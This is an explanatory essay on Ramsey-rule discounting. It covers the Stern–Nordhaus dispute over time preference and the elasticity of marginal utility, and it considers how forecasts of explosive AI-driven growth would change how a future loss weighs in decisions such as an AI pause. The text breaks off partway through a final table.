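# Ramsey-rule discounting when transformative AI promises explosive consumption growth

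## The Ramsey rule and why growth makes later consumption count for less

The Ramsey rule is a formula for the rate at which future consumption loses value relative to consumption today. It adds two things: how much less wellbeing counts merely because it comes later, and how much less an extra dollar benefits people who have become richer by then. The British Treasury uses the rule to appraise public investment. Climate economists have argued over it, most famously when Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about how much to spend on cutting emissions.

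AI could make the second part of the rule very large. Transformative AI means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. In some forecasts it brings explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times the historical rate, usually put at 30 percent a year. If that happens, people a few decades from now will be many times richer than people today. How much people today should pay to avoid a loss to those richer people bears directly on proposals for a pause, a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying more capable AI. The costs and benefits of a pause fall at different dates, so adding them up requires an exchange rate between those dates.

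### Present value and the discount factor

That exchange rate is the discount factor, the present value of one unit of consumption received at a given future date. *Discounting for climate change*, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, defines it as the most consumption worth giving up now to gain one unit t years later. The consumption discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the factor shrinks. If r is constant, the factor after t years is e^(−rt).

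Compounding makes small rates powerful over long periods. As the economist Christian Gollier (2024) shows in *Discounting*, a sure benefit of 100 is worth 95.24 today if it arrives in one year and the rate is 5 percent. If it arrives in a century it is worth 0.76. At 1 percent the same distant benefit would be worth about 37, so a gap of four percentage points changes the answer nearly fiftyfold. (Gollier compounds once a year here, while e^(−rt) compounds continuously. At ordinary rates the two barely differ.)

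### What an extra dollar does for a richer person

None of this explains why r should be above zero. Most of the explanation lies in the utility function, u(c), which assigns a level of wellbeing to each level of consumption c. Economists nearly always use this one:

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1

η is the elasticity of marginal utility, the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption adds. Under this function, marginal utility is c^(−η), so a 1 percent rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra unit by about η percent at every level of wealth. Greaves notes that economists hold η constant only to keep the mathematics tractable. Nobody has shown that the same value applies to a subsistence farmer and a billionaire, let alone to people richer than anyone now alive.

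The table sets today's consumption at 1 and the value of an extra dollar today at 1.

| η | Value of an extra dollar at twice today's consumption | At ten times today's consumption | Most utility that any rise in consumption can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | no limit |
| 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.056 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.032 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 |

In every row, an extra dollar adds less utility as consumption grows, but utility is bounded only where η is above 1. In the logarithmic case, η = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so the total grows without limit. When η is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the total approaches 1/(η − 1). A hundredfold rise in a person's consumption yields 99 percent of the maximum possible gain in utility when η is 2, but 68 percent when η is 1.25.

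### Deriving the rule

Two more quantities are needed. Consumption growth, g, is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, so that c_t = c_0·e^(gt). Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. The rule then follows in five steps:

1. Giving up a small amount k today costs k·u′(c_0) in wellbeing, where u′ is marginal utility.
2. Gaining one unit at date t adds e^(−ρt)·u′(c_t), as valued from today.
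3. The two balance when k = e^(−ρt)·u′(c_t)/u′(c_0). This k is the discount factor.
4. Because u′(c) = c^(−η), the ratio of marginal utilities is (c_t/c_0)^(−η), which equals e^(−ηgt).
5. The discount factor is therefore e^(−(ρ+ηg)t). Setting it equal to e^(−rt) gives r = ρ + ηg.

Pure time preference, ρ, would apply even if nobody ever got richer. The growth term, ηg, is separate from impatience and reflects the fact that later recipients already have more. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* calls the two parts "time preference" and "wealth effect". If consumption were going to shrink, the growth term would turn negative and push towards counting later consumption for more. Notation varies between sources (Greaves uses δ for pure time preference, and Gollier uses γ for the elasticity), but ρ, η and g keep the meanings above throughout.

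Gollier derives the growth term without a formula. Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and a policy would take a dollar from John and give Croesus a larger sum. An impartial judge, who does not know which of the two they will turn out to be, must decide how large that sum has to be for them to accept the policy. Suppose the judge says four dollars. An economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles consumption in about 35 years, so John can stand for a person today and Croesus for a person 35 years from now. Four dollars then are worth one dollar now, which is a discount rate of 4 percent a year. In the notation of the Ramsey rule, the judge's answer implies η = 2, and Gollier has set ρ at zero.

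In an ordinary case, ρ might be 1 percent, η 1 and g 2 percent, which makes r 3 percent. A loss of $1 million in 30 years is then worth about $407,000 today, which is the most worth paying now for a measure certain to prevent it. Pure time preference alone would reduce the $1 million to about $741,000. Growth reduces it further, to $407,000, because people will be 1.82 times as rich and each dollar they lose will matter 55 percent as much. If η were 2, the most worth paying would drop to about $223,000.

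Real calibrations look much like this one. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the British Treasury commissioned, lists the Treasury's current inputs as ρ = 0.5 percent, η = 1 and g = 2 percent. The Treasury adds one percentage point for catastrophic risk, which brings its rate to 3.5 percent. Freeman and Groom recommend cutting g to 1.5 percent because British growth has slowed. In the five well-known calibrations that Greaves tabulates, g ranges from 1.3 to 2 percent. Under a forecast of explosive growth, g would be 10 or 30 percent.

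The derivation makes three assumptions. First, steps 1 and 2 multiply an amount by marginal utility, which works only when the amount is small relative to total consumption. A catastrophe that wiped out half of all consumption would change c_t itself, so an analyst would have to compare levels of utility instead. Second, the derivation treats g as known. Freeman and Groom state the formal assumption that analysts know future consumption with certainty, which nobody does in the case of AI. Third, it combines everything people value into one quantity called consumption. Gollier points out that a particular good can grow scarcer while the economy grows, in which case a unit of it may be worth more later. Rice and ecosystems can therefore have different discount rates in the same economy.

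Deaths raise a further difficulty because the formula covers only consumption, so a death must be given a monetary value before it can be included. Economists usually use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction. If people will pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $10 million. Richer people will pay more, so the VSL can rise while the growth term in the discount rate reduces its present value.

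### Ramsey's own view

The rule is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher who was working on a different problem. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he asked how much of its income a nation should save. His answer depended on a state he called Bliss, the highest rate of enjoyment that an economy can reach or approach. A nation should save until the enjoyment lost by saving one more pound equals the enjoyment gained by getting closer to Bliss sooner. Ramsey assumed that economic causes alone could never yield unlimited enjoyment, so his theory included a form of bounded utility from the start. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300, which he admitted was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

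One reason the figure is so high is that Ramsey set ρ at zero. Discounting later enjoyments, he wrote, is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". This is an objection to discounting utility, though people often quote it as an objection to all discounting. Later in the same paper, Ramsey treats the discounting of money separately. Anyone who can borrow or lend at interest must discount money at the interest rate, because they can always exchange a pound now for a pound plus interest next year. They may discount enjoyments at quite a different rate, since the marginal utility of money to them may change as their spending rises or falls. So someone who agrees with Ramsey and puts ρ at zero still discounts future money at the rate ηg, which is high if growth is explosive.

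Freeman and Groom credit Ramsey with the rule, but Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, say that his 1928 paper does not contain it. This matters little, because the rule follows easily from a result Ramsey did derive. When he allows for a positive ρ, he finds that marginal utility along the best path falls at the rate r − ρ. Under the standard utility function, marginal utility falls at the rate ηg, and equating the two rates gives the modern formula, r = ρ + ηg.

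Ramsey's private opinion is less clear. In an earlier after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge society, he said of the eventual death of the world that its "present value at compound discount is almost nothing". Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, endorses the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was giving a personal discount rate in the talk and a public one in the paper. Beard and Kaczmarek suspect instead that Ramsey borrowed the utilitarian position to give the paper a coherent moral framework. Later economists adopted or argued against the published view. Gollier adopts it and compares a positive ρ between generations to racism.

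### One number, three jobs

Of the three inputs, ρ is mostly a question of ethics and g is a forecast. η is more awkward because it has three roles at once in the standard model, which Greaves sets out.

- **Smoothing over time.** This is the job in the Ramsey rule. A higher η means a stronger objection to giving more to later people who are already better off.
- **Aversion to inequality among people alive together.** Picture moving money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000 in a leaky bucket. A person who would still approve the transfer with up to 60 percent lost on the way is committed to η = 1.
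- **Aversion to risk.** Offer someone an even chance of $50 or $150. With η at 1, the gamble is worth about $87 for certain; with η at 2, it is worth $75.

A person's attitudes to risk, inequality and time need not be equally strong. As Greaves says, someone can coherently mind risk very little and inequality a great deal. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed more than 3,000 people and found that the three attitudes were only weakly correlated.

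The British evidence that Freeman and Groom collect seems more consistent with a single value of η. Tax schedules imply an η of about 1.5, the response of national consumption to interest rates about 1.6, surveys of life satisfaction about 1.3, and insurance purchases about 2.2. The pooled estimate is 1.53, and a statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that all four share one value. This does not overturn the survey, because population averages can be close even when the person who most dislikes risk is not the person who most dislikes inequality. Freeman and Groom give the private estimates less weight than the social ones and settle on 1.25, which they describe as a deliberate calibration. How people behave is also only partial evidence about how a government ought to value the future.

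Raising η has opposing effects when a model includes both growth and danger. Greaves describes this for climate policy. A higher η raises the discount rate, which weakens the case for cutting emissions to benefit a richer future. But it also strengthens the case by putting more weight on regions and scenarios in which the people harmed are poorer than those who would pay for the cuts. With AI, a high η also shrinks the present value of money lost in a world that AI has made rich, while making a gamble between enormous wealth and ruin look much worse. An analyst who wants a high η for discounting and a low one for risk has to replace the standard model with one that separates the two.

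## The dispute between Stern and Nordhaus over pure time preference

In 2005 the British government asked Nicholas Stern, then head of its Government Economic Service, to report on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review, published in October 2006, concluded that unchecked warming would do harm equivalent to losing at least 5 percent of world output every year, now and forever, and that avoiding the worst of it would cost about 1 percent. Stern wanted immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Most economists who had modelled the problem preferred modest cuts that would tighten over the decades. The best known of them was William Nordhaus of Yale, who had built the climate-economy model DICE. In a long 2007 review of Stern's report, Nordhaus traced most of their disagreement to the discount rate.

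Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, compared Stern's target with the gradual programmes that Nordhaus and others favoured. Stern's target required emissions to fall by about 3 percent a year, starting almost immediately, and would hold expected warming to about 2°C a century later. Under the gradual programmes, expected warming would be about 2.5°C by then and still rising.

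### Stern's parameters

Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent, which makes r 1.4 percent. Like Ramsey, he held that a person's date of birth is no reason to count their wellbeing for less. His only reason for pure time discounting was that future people might never exist, so his 0.1 percent is entirely a yearly chance of human extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century.

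Beard and Kaczmarek point out that if the extinction risk Stern assumes applied today, a person would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. They add that ρ should include only background risk, meaning risk that the decision at hand cannot change. An analyst studying a pause in AI development should therefore count the danger from AI itself among the costs and benefits, not in the discount rate, because the pause is supposed to alter that danger.

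Weitzman shows that Stern's choice of η = 1 conveniently removes growth from the discounting of proportional losses. Suppose a society gives up a share of its output now to save a share of its output later. Output grows at g while the discount factor shrinks at r, so the present value of the later share falls at the rate r − g, which equals (η − 1)g + ρ. When η is 1, only ρ remains. Because Stern's ρ is close to zero, a loss of 5 percent of output in 100 years is worth almost as much as a loss of 5 percent today, however rich people become in the meantime.

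Weitzman reduces the Stern Review to one trade, paying 1 percent of output now to prevent damage of 5 percent of output a century from now. The benefit is 4.5 times the cost with Stern's parameters, but about a tenth of the cost with a discount rate (r) of 6 percent and consumption growth (g) of 2 percent. At those rates, the payment would break even only if it prevented damage of roughly 55 percent of output, which is far too large for the Ramsey rule to apply.

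Stern's damage estimates were also high. Weitzman puts the usual range at 0 to 3 percent of output, and suspects that the true cost of Stern's programme was at least twice what he thought. But these differences matter much less than the discount rate. If damage is cut to 3 percent and the cost is doubled to 2 percent, the programme's benefits are still about 1.4 times its costs at Stern's rate.

### Nordhaus's parameters

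Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5 percent and η at 2, which gives r of 5.5 percent when consumption grows at about 2 percent a year. He chose these values so that saving and the return on capital in DICE would resemble those in the real economy, where he took the real return on capital to be around 5.5 percent.

Matching the Ramsey rule to an observed return does not determine ρ, because with r and g taken from data the rule is one equation with two unknowns, and many pairs of ρ and η fit equally well. Weitzman guessed that most economists would find a "trio of twos" reasonable, with ρ and g at 2 percent and η at 2, which gives a rate of 6 percent. He notes that ρ of zero and η of 3, with the same growth rate, also give 6 percent. Someone can therefore agree with Stern and Ramsey that future people count equally and still arrive at a higher rate than Nordhaus's.

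### What the rate did to the carbon price

Stern put the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide at about $85 if emissions went on unchecked. Nordhaus quoted his prices per tonne of carbon, which makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so Stern's figure is about $312 per tonne of carbon. Nordhaus's optimal price for 2015 was about $35 per tonne of carbon.

Nordhaus then ran DICE again with Stern's ρ and η, changing nothing else. The optimal carbon price for 2015 rose to about $360, and the optimal cut in emissions that year rose from 14 percent to just over half. These results were very close to Stern's. In a third run, Nordhaus kept ρ at 0.1 percent but raised η to about 3, so that the return on capital again matched the one he observed. The price returned to roughly its original level. Given these three runs, I doubt the dispute was about ρ alone, however the participants described it.

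Stern's team published some results with other parameters in a postscript and presented them as a sign that its conclusions were robust. Weitzman reads the same results as showing nearly the opposite, because the strong conclusions did not hold at higher discount rates.

Nordhaus also devised a thought experiment to show the consequences of a near-zero ρ. In it, scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will do no harm until 2200 and will then reduce each year's consumption by 0.1 percent forever. By Stern's method, people today should be willing to make a one-time payment of up to 56 percent of a year's world consumption to remove it.

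The figure is easy to reproduce. When η is 1, only ρ reduces the weight of later losses, and at 0.1 percent a year it does so very slowly. The discounted losses from 2200 onwards add up to about 82 percent of one year's consumption. Under logarithmic utility, giving up 56 percent of consumption for a single year reduces welfare by the same amount. With Nordhaus's parameters, the most worth giving up is about 0.003 percent of one year's consumption.

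Nordhaus thought the 56 percent figure was absurd. Stern's defenders can answer that the loss, though tiny in any year, continues for many centuries and affects a great many people. But the example shows how much of Stern's total lies in the very distant future. Nordhaus calculated that more than half of the Review's damages occur after 2800, and no economic model is useful that far ahead.

### How much of the gap comes from each parameter

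Stern and Nordhaus used different growth forecasts, which makes their discount rates harder to compare. If both assume g of 2 percent, Stern's rate becomes 2.1 percent and Nordhaus's stays at 5.5 percent. Of the 3.4-percentage-point gap, 1.4 points come from the difference in ρ and 2 from the difference in η. The table swaps the parameters one at a time and adds Weitzman's values, which are 2 percent for ρ and g and 2 for η.

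| Parameters, with g at 2 percent | ρ | η | r | Worth today of $1 million lost in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $122,000 |
| Nordhaus's ρ, Stern's η | 1.5% | 1 | 3.5% | $30,200 |
| Stern's ρ, Nordhaus's η | 0.1% | 2 | 4.1% | $16,600 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | $4,100 |
| Weitzman's trio of twos | 2% | 2 | 6.0% | $2,500 |

The present value of the loss a century from now is 30 times as high under Stern's parameters as under Nordhaus's. The difference in ρ accounts for a factor of about 4, and the difference in η for a factor of about 7. The contribution of η to the gap between the two discount rates is proportional to g, so at 30 percent growth it would be 30 percentage points, while the contribution of ρ would stay at 1.4.

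In 2007, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta accepted a very low ρ but thought that η deserved as much attention. He considered an η of 1 too low because it gives so little weight to the fact that the people paying are poorer than the people who benefit.

His argument concerned the saving rate that Stern's parameters imply. In an economy where capital always earns 4 percent and nothing else drives growth, consumption grows at 4 percent times s, the share of income saved. The Ramsey rule requires 4 = ρ + ηg, so with Stern's parameters g must be 3.9 percent, and s must be 97.5 percent. No society would agree to live on a fortieth of its income to make its already richer descendants even richer. Raising η to 2 lowers the saving rate to about 49 percent, and using both of Nordhaus's parameters lowers it to about 31 percent.

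The result depends heavily on that simple economy, though. In most growth models, technology drives long-run growth and extra capital earns less and less. If capital earns a third of national income and never wears out, the best steady-state saving rate is a third of g/r. Stern's figures for g and r then imply saving of about 31 percent, which is high but not implausible. Dasgupta's 97.5 percent is therefore weak evidence against η = 1 in particular, but his more general point that η needs as careful a defence as ρ still holds.

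A high η also has awkward implications. Nordhaus described η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. Beard and Kaczmarek recount that Stern and his colleague Chris Taylor asked him whether he would also apply it within a generation. If η is 3, a transfer from a wealthy person to someone with a fifth as much does good even if more than 99 percent of the money is lost. At Nordhaus's usual 2, it does good with up to 96 percent lost, and few people who discount at 5.5 percent favour redistribution on that scale.

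Gollier finds the same inconsistency throughout public policy. Governments discount benefits to future people because those people will be richer, yet they seldom give less weight to benefits that go to rich people today. He thinks they should use the same value of η in both cases. Beard and Kaczmarek instead take marginal utility to be a fact about people that research can measure, and would put any further concern for equality into ρ. That would give ρ a second meaning and make it depend on growth, so it would no longer be the parameter Stern and Nordhaus disputed.

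### Rates as ethical judgements

Economists call Stern's approach prescriptive and Nordhaus's descriptive. The prescriptive argument is that impatience is reasonable in someone deciding when to spend their own money, as Gollier says, but a generation that sets a public discount rate by discounting a later generation's wellbeing is deciding about other people's lives. Weitzman objects that this is paternalistic, because Stern overrides the preferences of living people, who vote, pay the taxes and show by their saving that they care more about the near future. The objection has some force as a point about democratic authority, but it does not show that the voters are right about what they owe to people who have no vote.

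The prescriptive economist holds that a given amount of wellbeing is equally valuable whenever it occurs. Beard and Kaczmarek accept this but deny that it makes ρ zero. Parents may put their own children first without believing that other children's lives are worth less. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen extends this reasoning to whole generations, since the next generation is collectively our children and later ones are more and more distantly related to us. Mogensen admits that this kind of concern depends on distance in the family tree, which years measure only roughly. Over 30 years, when many of the people affected are already alive, it gives little reason to discount.

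On the prescriptive view, choosing η is also an ethical question, because η sets how much a rich person's extra dollar counts, and thought experiments such as the leaky bucket are the way to answer it. Thoughtful people give very different answers, and the resulting carbon prices differ severalfold. An analyst who picks η by reflection therefore has to show results for several values, because results for a single value would mainly reflect the analyst's views on inequality.

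### Rates read from behaviour

Nordhaus argued that money spent on cutting emissions could go into other investments instead, and that if those earn 5.5 percent, a climate project that earns 2 percent leaves future people worse off. At 5.5 percent, about $4,100 invested today becomes $1 million in a century. Someone who uses Stern's rate of pure time preference and assumes 2 percent growth would pay up to $122,000 today for a measure that delivers the same million. Gollier thinks the argument is strongest when the money for the new project comes out of the higher-earning investment.

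This argument works only if somebody makes the other investment, keeps it going for 100 years and gives the proceeds to the people whom climate change has harmed. No such fund exists. If the present generation spends the money on itself instead of cutting emissions, the high return on capital won't benefit anyone in 2107.

The descriptive argument also treats market returns as evidence of how people value the future. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain, the interest rate reflects the marginal saver, who is just indifferent between saving and borrowing. That person is mostly planning for their own old age and perhaps their children. People born a century from now do not trade in today's markets, and returns on shares or factories include compensation for risk, which is unrelated to patience. Market returns are therefore much better evidence of what investors can earn than of ρ.

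Nordhaus held that economists should take people's preferences as they are, and he compared Stern's position to that of an imperial planner deciding for the world. But letting the preferences of people alive today determine what happens to their descendants is also an ethical position, and Nordhaus needs an argument for it just as Stern does for his.

Stern (2013) returned to the dispute in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, accusing many of those who apply standard discounting of two serious analytical errors. The first is paying too little attention to how large the damage might be. Severe damage would slow or reverse growth and so change the discount rate, which means economists can't set the rate independently of the damage. This criticism applies to any fixed rate, including the 1.4 percent in his own Review. The second error is overlooking the problems with information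 from markets.

### Weitzman's third position

Weitzman agreed with Nordhaus that Stern's discount rate was too low. He called ρ near zero a "decidedly minority" view and said an η of 1 was the lowest value almost any economist would consider. Yet he thought Stern might be right about what to do, for a reason the formal model in the Review did not capture.

Stern's and Nordhaus's models both focus on how to spread consumption between a poorer present and a richer future. Weitzman thought the more important question was how much insurance to buy against a small chance of a disaster too severe for ordinary savings to offset. In such a disaster future people would be poor, so the growth term would no longer justify giving their consumption less weight. He pointed out that the Stern Review was full of informal warnings about extreme outcomes, but that Stern had never properly connected them to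 the formal analysis. Weitzman also developed much of the mathematics of how uncertainty about growth changes the discount rate.

A weakness of his position is that a case for action based on rare disasters depends on their probabilities, which nobody knows well. This moves the argument from ethics to the likelihood of extreme outcomes, on which economists agreed no more than they had on the ethics.

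### Where the dispute stands

Experts have moved towards a discount rate between Stern's and the one Nordhaus used in 2007, but closer to Stern's. Around the turn of the century, Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for their preferred rate, and their answers averaged about 4 percent. *Discounting Disentangled*, a 2018 paper by Moritz Drupp and colleagues, surveyed over 200 economists who had written on discounting. Their median recommended rate was 2 percent, and more than three-quarters found that rate acceptable.

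For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent and the average was 1.1 percent. For η, the median was 1 and the average was 1.35. Most respondents did not simply apply the Ramsey rule to their own inputs. With growth of 1.7 percent, the average inputs would give about 3.4 percent, but the average recommended rate was about 2.3 percent. Respondents who agreed on 2 percent therefore disagreed a lot about the reasons for it, and it is not safe to apply that rate to an economy with a very different growth rate.

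Nordhaus also changed his parameters. In the 2013 and 2016 versions of DICE, he kept ρ at 1.5 percent and lowered η to 1.45, which gives a rate of 4.4 percent if growth is 2 percent. In the 2016 version, the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 was about $31, or roughly $200 with Stern's discounting. In the 2023 version, Nordhaus and Lintao Barrage set ρ at 0.1 percent and η at 0.95, almost the same as Stern's values. They then added about 2.5 points because the payoff from climate investment is risky, which brings the rate back to about 4.5 percent in the near term. This risk adjustment now accounts for most of the difference between their rate and Stern's. They still justify the new parameters descriptively, by their fit to a safe return of about 2 percent.

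Governments differ in how they set discount rates and in the rates they choose. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget sets rates for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. The 2003 version told agencies to use 7 percent, based on the pre-tax return to private capital, and 3 percent, based on the return on government bonds. It also let them test a lower rate when effects reach later generations. Gollier calls the 7 percent rate "incredibly high". The 2023 revision replaced both rates with 2 percent, again based on interest rates. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 circular, which brought back the 7 and 3 percent rates.

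The British Treasury uses the Ramsey rule to set a discount rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, so the government that commissioned the Stern Review had an official rate more than twice as high as Stern's. After 30 years the rate declines in steps, as Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) shows, on a schedule that Oxera, an economics consultancy, described in 2002. Freeman and Groom propose changes to η and g that would nearly cancel out, lowering the growth term, ηg, from 2 percent to just under 1.9 percent.

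| Official rate | Worth today of $1 million lost in 30 years |
|---|---|
| US, 2003 circular, higher rate: 7% | $131,000 |
| UK Treasury: 3.5% | $356,000 |
| US, 2003 circular, lower rate: 3% | $412,000 |
| US, 2023 circular: 2% | $552,000 |

A change of administration in Washington can thus make a loss 30 years away count for a quarter as much as before, if the agency relies on the 7 percent figure. All of these rates also assume fairly ordinary growth. The British Treasury includes that growth in its formula, and the American rates come from returns investors earned while the economy grew at a broadly similar pace.

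## From a forecast of explosive growth to a discount rate

People who forecast explosive growth think AI will remove the main limit on how fast a rich economy can grow, which is the number of available workers.

### Why AI might speed up growth

A rich economy can turn part of its output into new machines every year, but not into new workers. Machines need people to run them, so each extra machine adds less output than the last, and output per person in rich countries has grown by only about 2 percent a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews what economic theory predicts once machines can do the work themselves. In the simplest case, output is proportional to the number of machines. Suppose a machine produces enough in a year to buy another like it, people reinvest 35 percent of output, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of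 machines and output then both grow by 30 percent a year, even without new inventions. If inventions also raise what each machine can produce, growth keeps accelerating.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate that an AI worker might cost about $15,000, based on the prices they used for computing hardware able to match a human brain. In their model, AI workers at that price push growth above 30 percent a year if people save at least a fifth of their income, roughly what Western countries have saved in the past. The estimate excludes the cost of a robot body and assumes software as efficient as the brain.

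Research creates a second feedback loop. More AI researchers find more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more AI researchers. Ideas get harder to find, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the loop can still accelerate growth. They use an estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by 0.32 percent. With that estimate, growth accelerates as long as 1 percent more machines and AI workers would raise output by more than 0.68 percent.

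Erdil and Besiroglu take their 30 percent threshold for explosive growth from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) instead derive a growth rate of 20 to 30 percent from Moore's Law, the long-run trend of improvement in chips. They expect output in a fully automated economy to grow about as fast as the stock of computing hardware.

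Growth might take off well before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations with GATE, a growth model from the research group Epoch AI. In these simulations, growth can pass 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of economically useful tasks, although growth above 30 percent requires AI that can do 50 to 70 percent of them. The default run has the economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. When they add several obstacles to investment and hiring, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

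### Bottlenecks and physical limits

The main case against explosive growth concerns the tasks that AI does not take over. If production needs every task, the scarcest one limits the total, however cheap the others become. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links and work out how much they matter. Imagine that AI could do a share s of the economy's work, measured by cost, in unlimited quantities. Output would rise by a factor of

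(1/(1 − s))^(ε/(1 − ε)),

where ε, which is below 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They put cognitive work that AI could do at about a third of the economy and ε at 0.3. Unlimited free cognitive work would then raise output by less than a fifth. With ε at 0.5 the gain would be 50 percent, and with ε at 0.75 output would more than triple. A great deal therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured in an economy with capable AI.

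Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time, including automation of research. If machines keep improving relative to workers as fast as they have across American business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13 percent above its present trend. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth nears 10 percent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. If they must, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

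One candidate for such a task is checking the AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats verification as the last weak link, so that even if AI did 99 percent of the execution, the remaining 1 percent of human oversight would hold growth back. (*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also cites one of the lowest estimates in the debate, Daron Acemoglu's upper bound of 0.66 percent extra productivity over ten years.)

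When automation makes some goods cheap, a growing share of people's spending also shifts to whatever remains slow to produce, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Televisions, for example, have become cheap while health care and child care have become more expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, replied to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), which gives the example of a pizzeria that becomes more efficient as it grows. Its customers eventually tire of pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. Self-reinforcing growth in one business may therefore not carry over to the whole economy. This is a fair warning about extrapolating from simple models, but the reply doesn't estimate how much the effect would reduce growth. Erdil and Besiroglu make the same complaint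 about many of the arguments against them.

Physical limits seem a weaker objection, at least over a few decades. Trammell and Korinek accept that a fixed resource with no good substitute would eventually stop growth. But natural resources earn less than 5 percent of world income, and humanity's energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the earth's surface. If land and other fixed resources kept a 5 percent share of income, a fully automated economy would settle at a growth rate 20 times its rate of technical progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would yield growth of 20 percent. Electricity grids and chip production could still slow growth for years, and Growiec and Prettner assume that they won't.

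### Estimates from 2026

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with good track records and the American public. The median forecast in every group was for the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Asked to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists still expected growth of only 3.5 percent in 2050. AI experts expected 5.3 percent, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

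Recent advances in AI may not settle whether growth will be explosive. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe AI capabilities are already exploding, yet they think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that growth that high would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy and people to keep spending heavily on the things it makes cheap. They have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They also quote much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry: 10 to 15 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and yearly doublings in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas.

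Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer growth from the largest technology firms' spending. They reason that the spending pays off only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold, and they allow for further jumps of the same size. This method can be no better than the firms' judgement. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper, presents three scenarios for 2030, ranging from a barely visible effect to growth of 15 percent, but attaches no probabilities to them.

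| Estimate | What it assumes | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, all groups | Respondents' own expectations | 2.5% |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | Machines improve as in the past | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% by 2050 |
| Moll and Imas | Rapid AI progress, slow economic change | 4–5% for 10–15 years |
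| Wachter and Wachter | AI investment pays off, with possible further jumps | About 7% in the long run |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Whole economy automates like computing | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme case | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work | 15% in 2030 |
| Growiec and Prettner | Full automation without energy or chip shortages | 20–30% |

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts that growth will reach 30 percent or more by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. So far the economic data do not show which view is right. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found a steep rise in data-centre investment by mid-2026 but only small effects on productivity.

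### What growth does to a fixed loss

The next table applies the Ramsey rule to this range. In each case, a loss of $1 million occurs 30 years from now, ρ is 1 percent, and the growth rate is constant.

| Growth (g) | How many times richer people are | Worth today if η = 1 | Worth today if η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8 | $407,000 | $223,000 |
| 5% | 4.5 | $165,000 | $36,900 |
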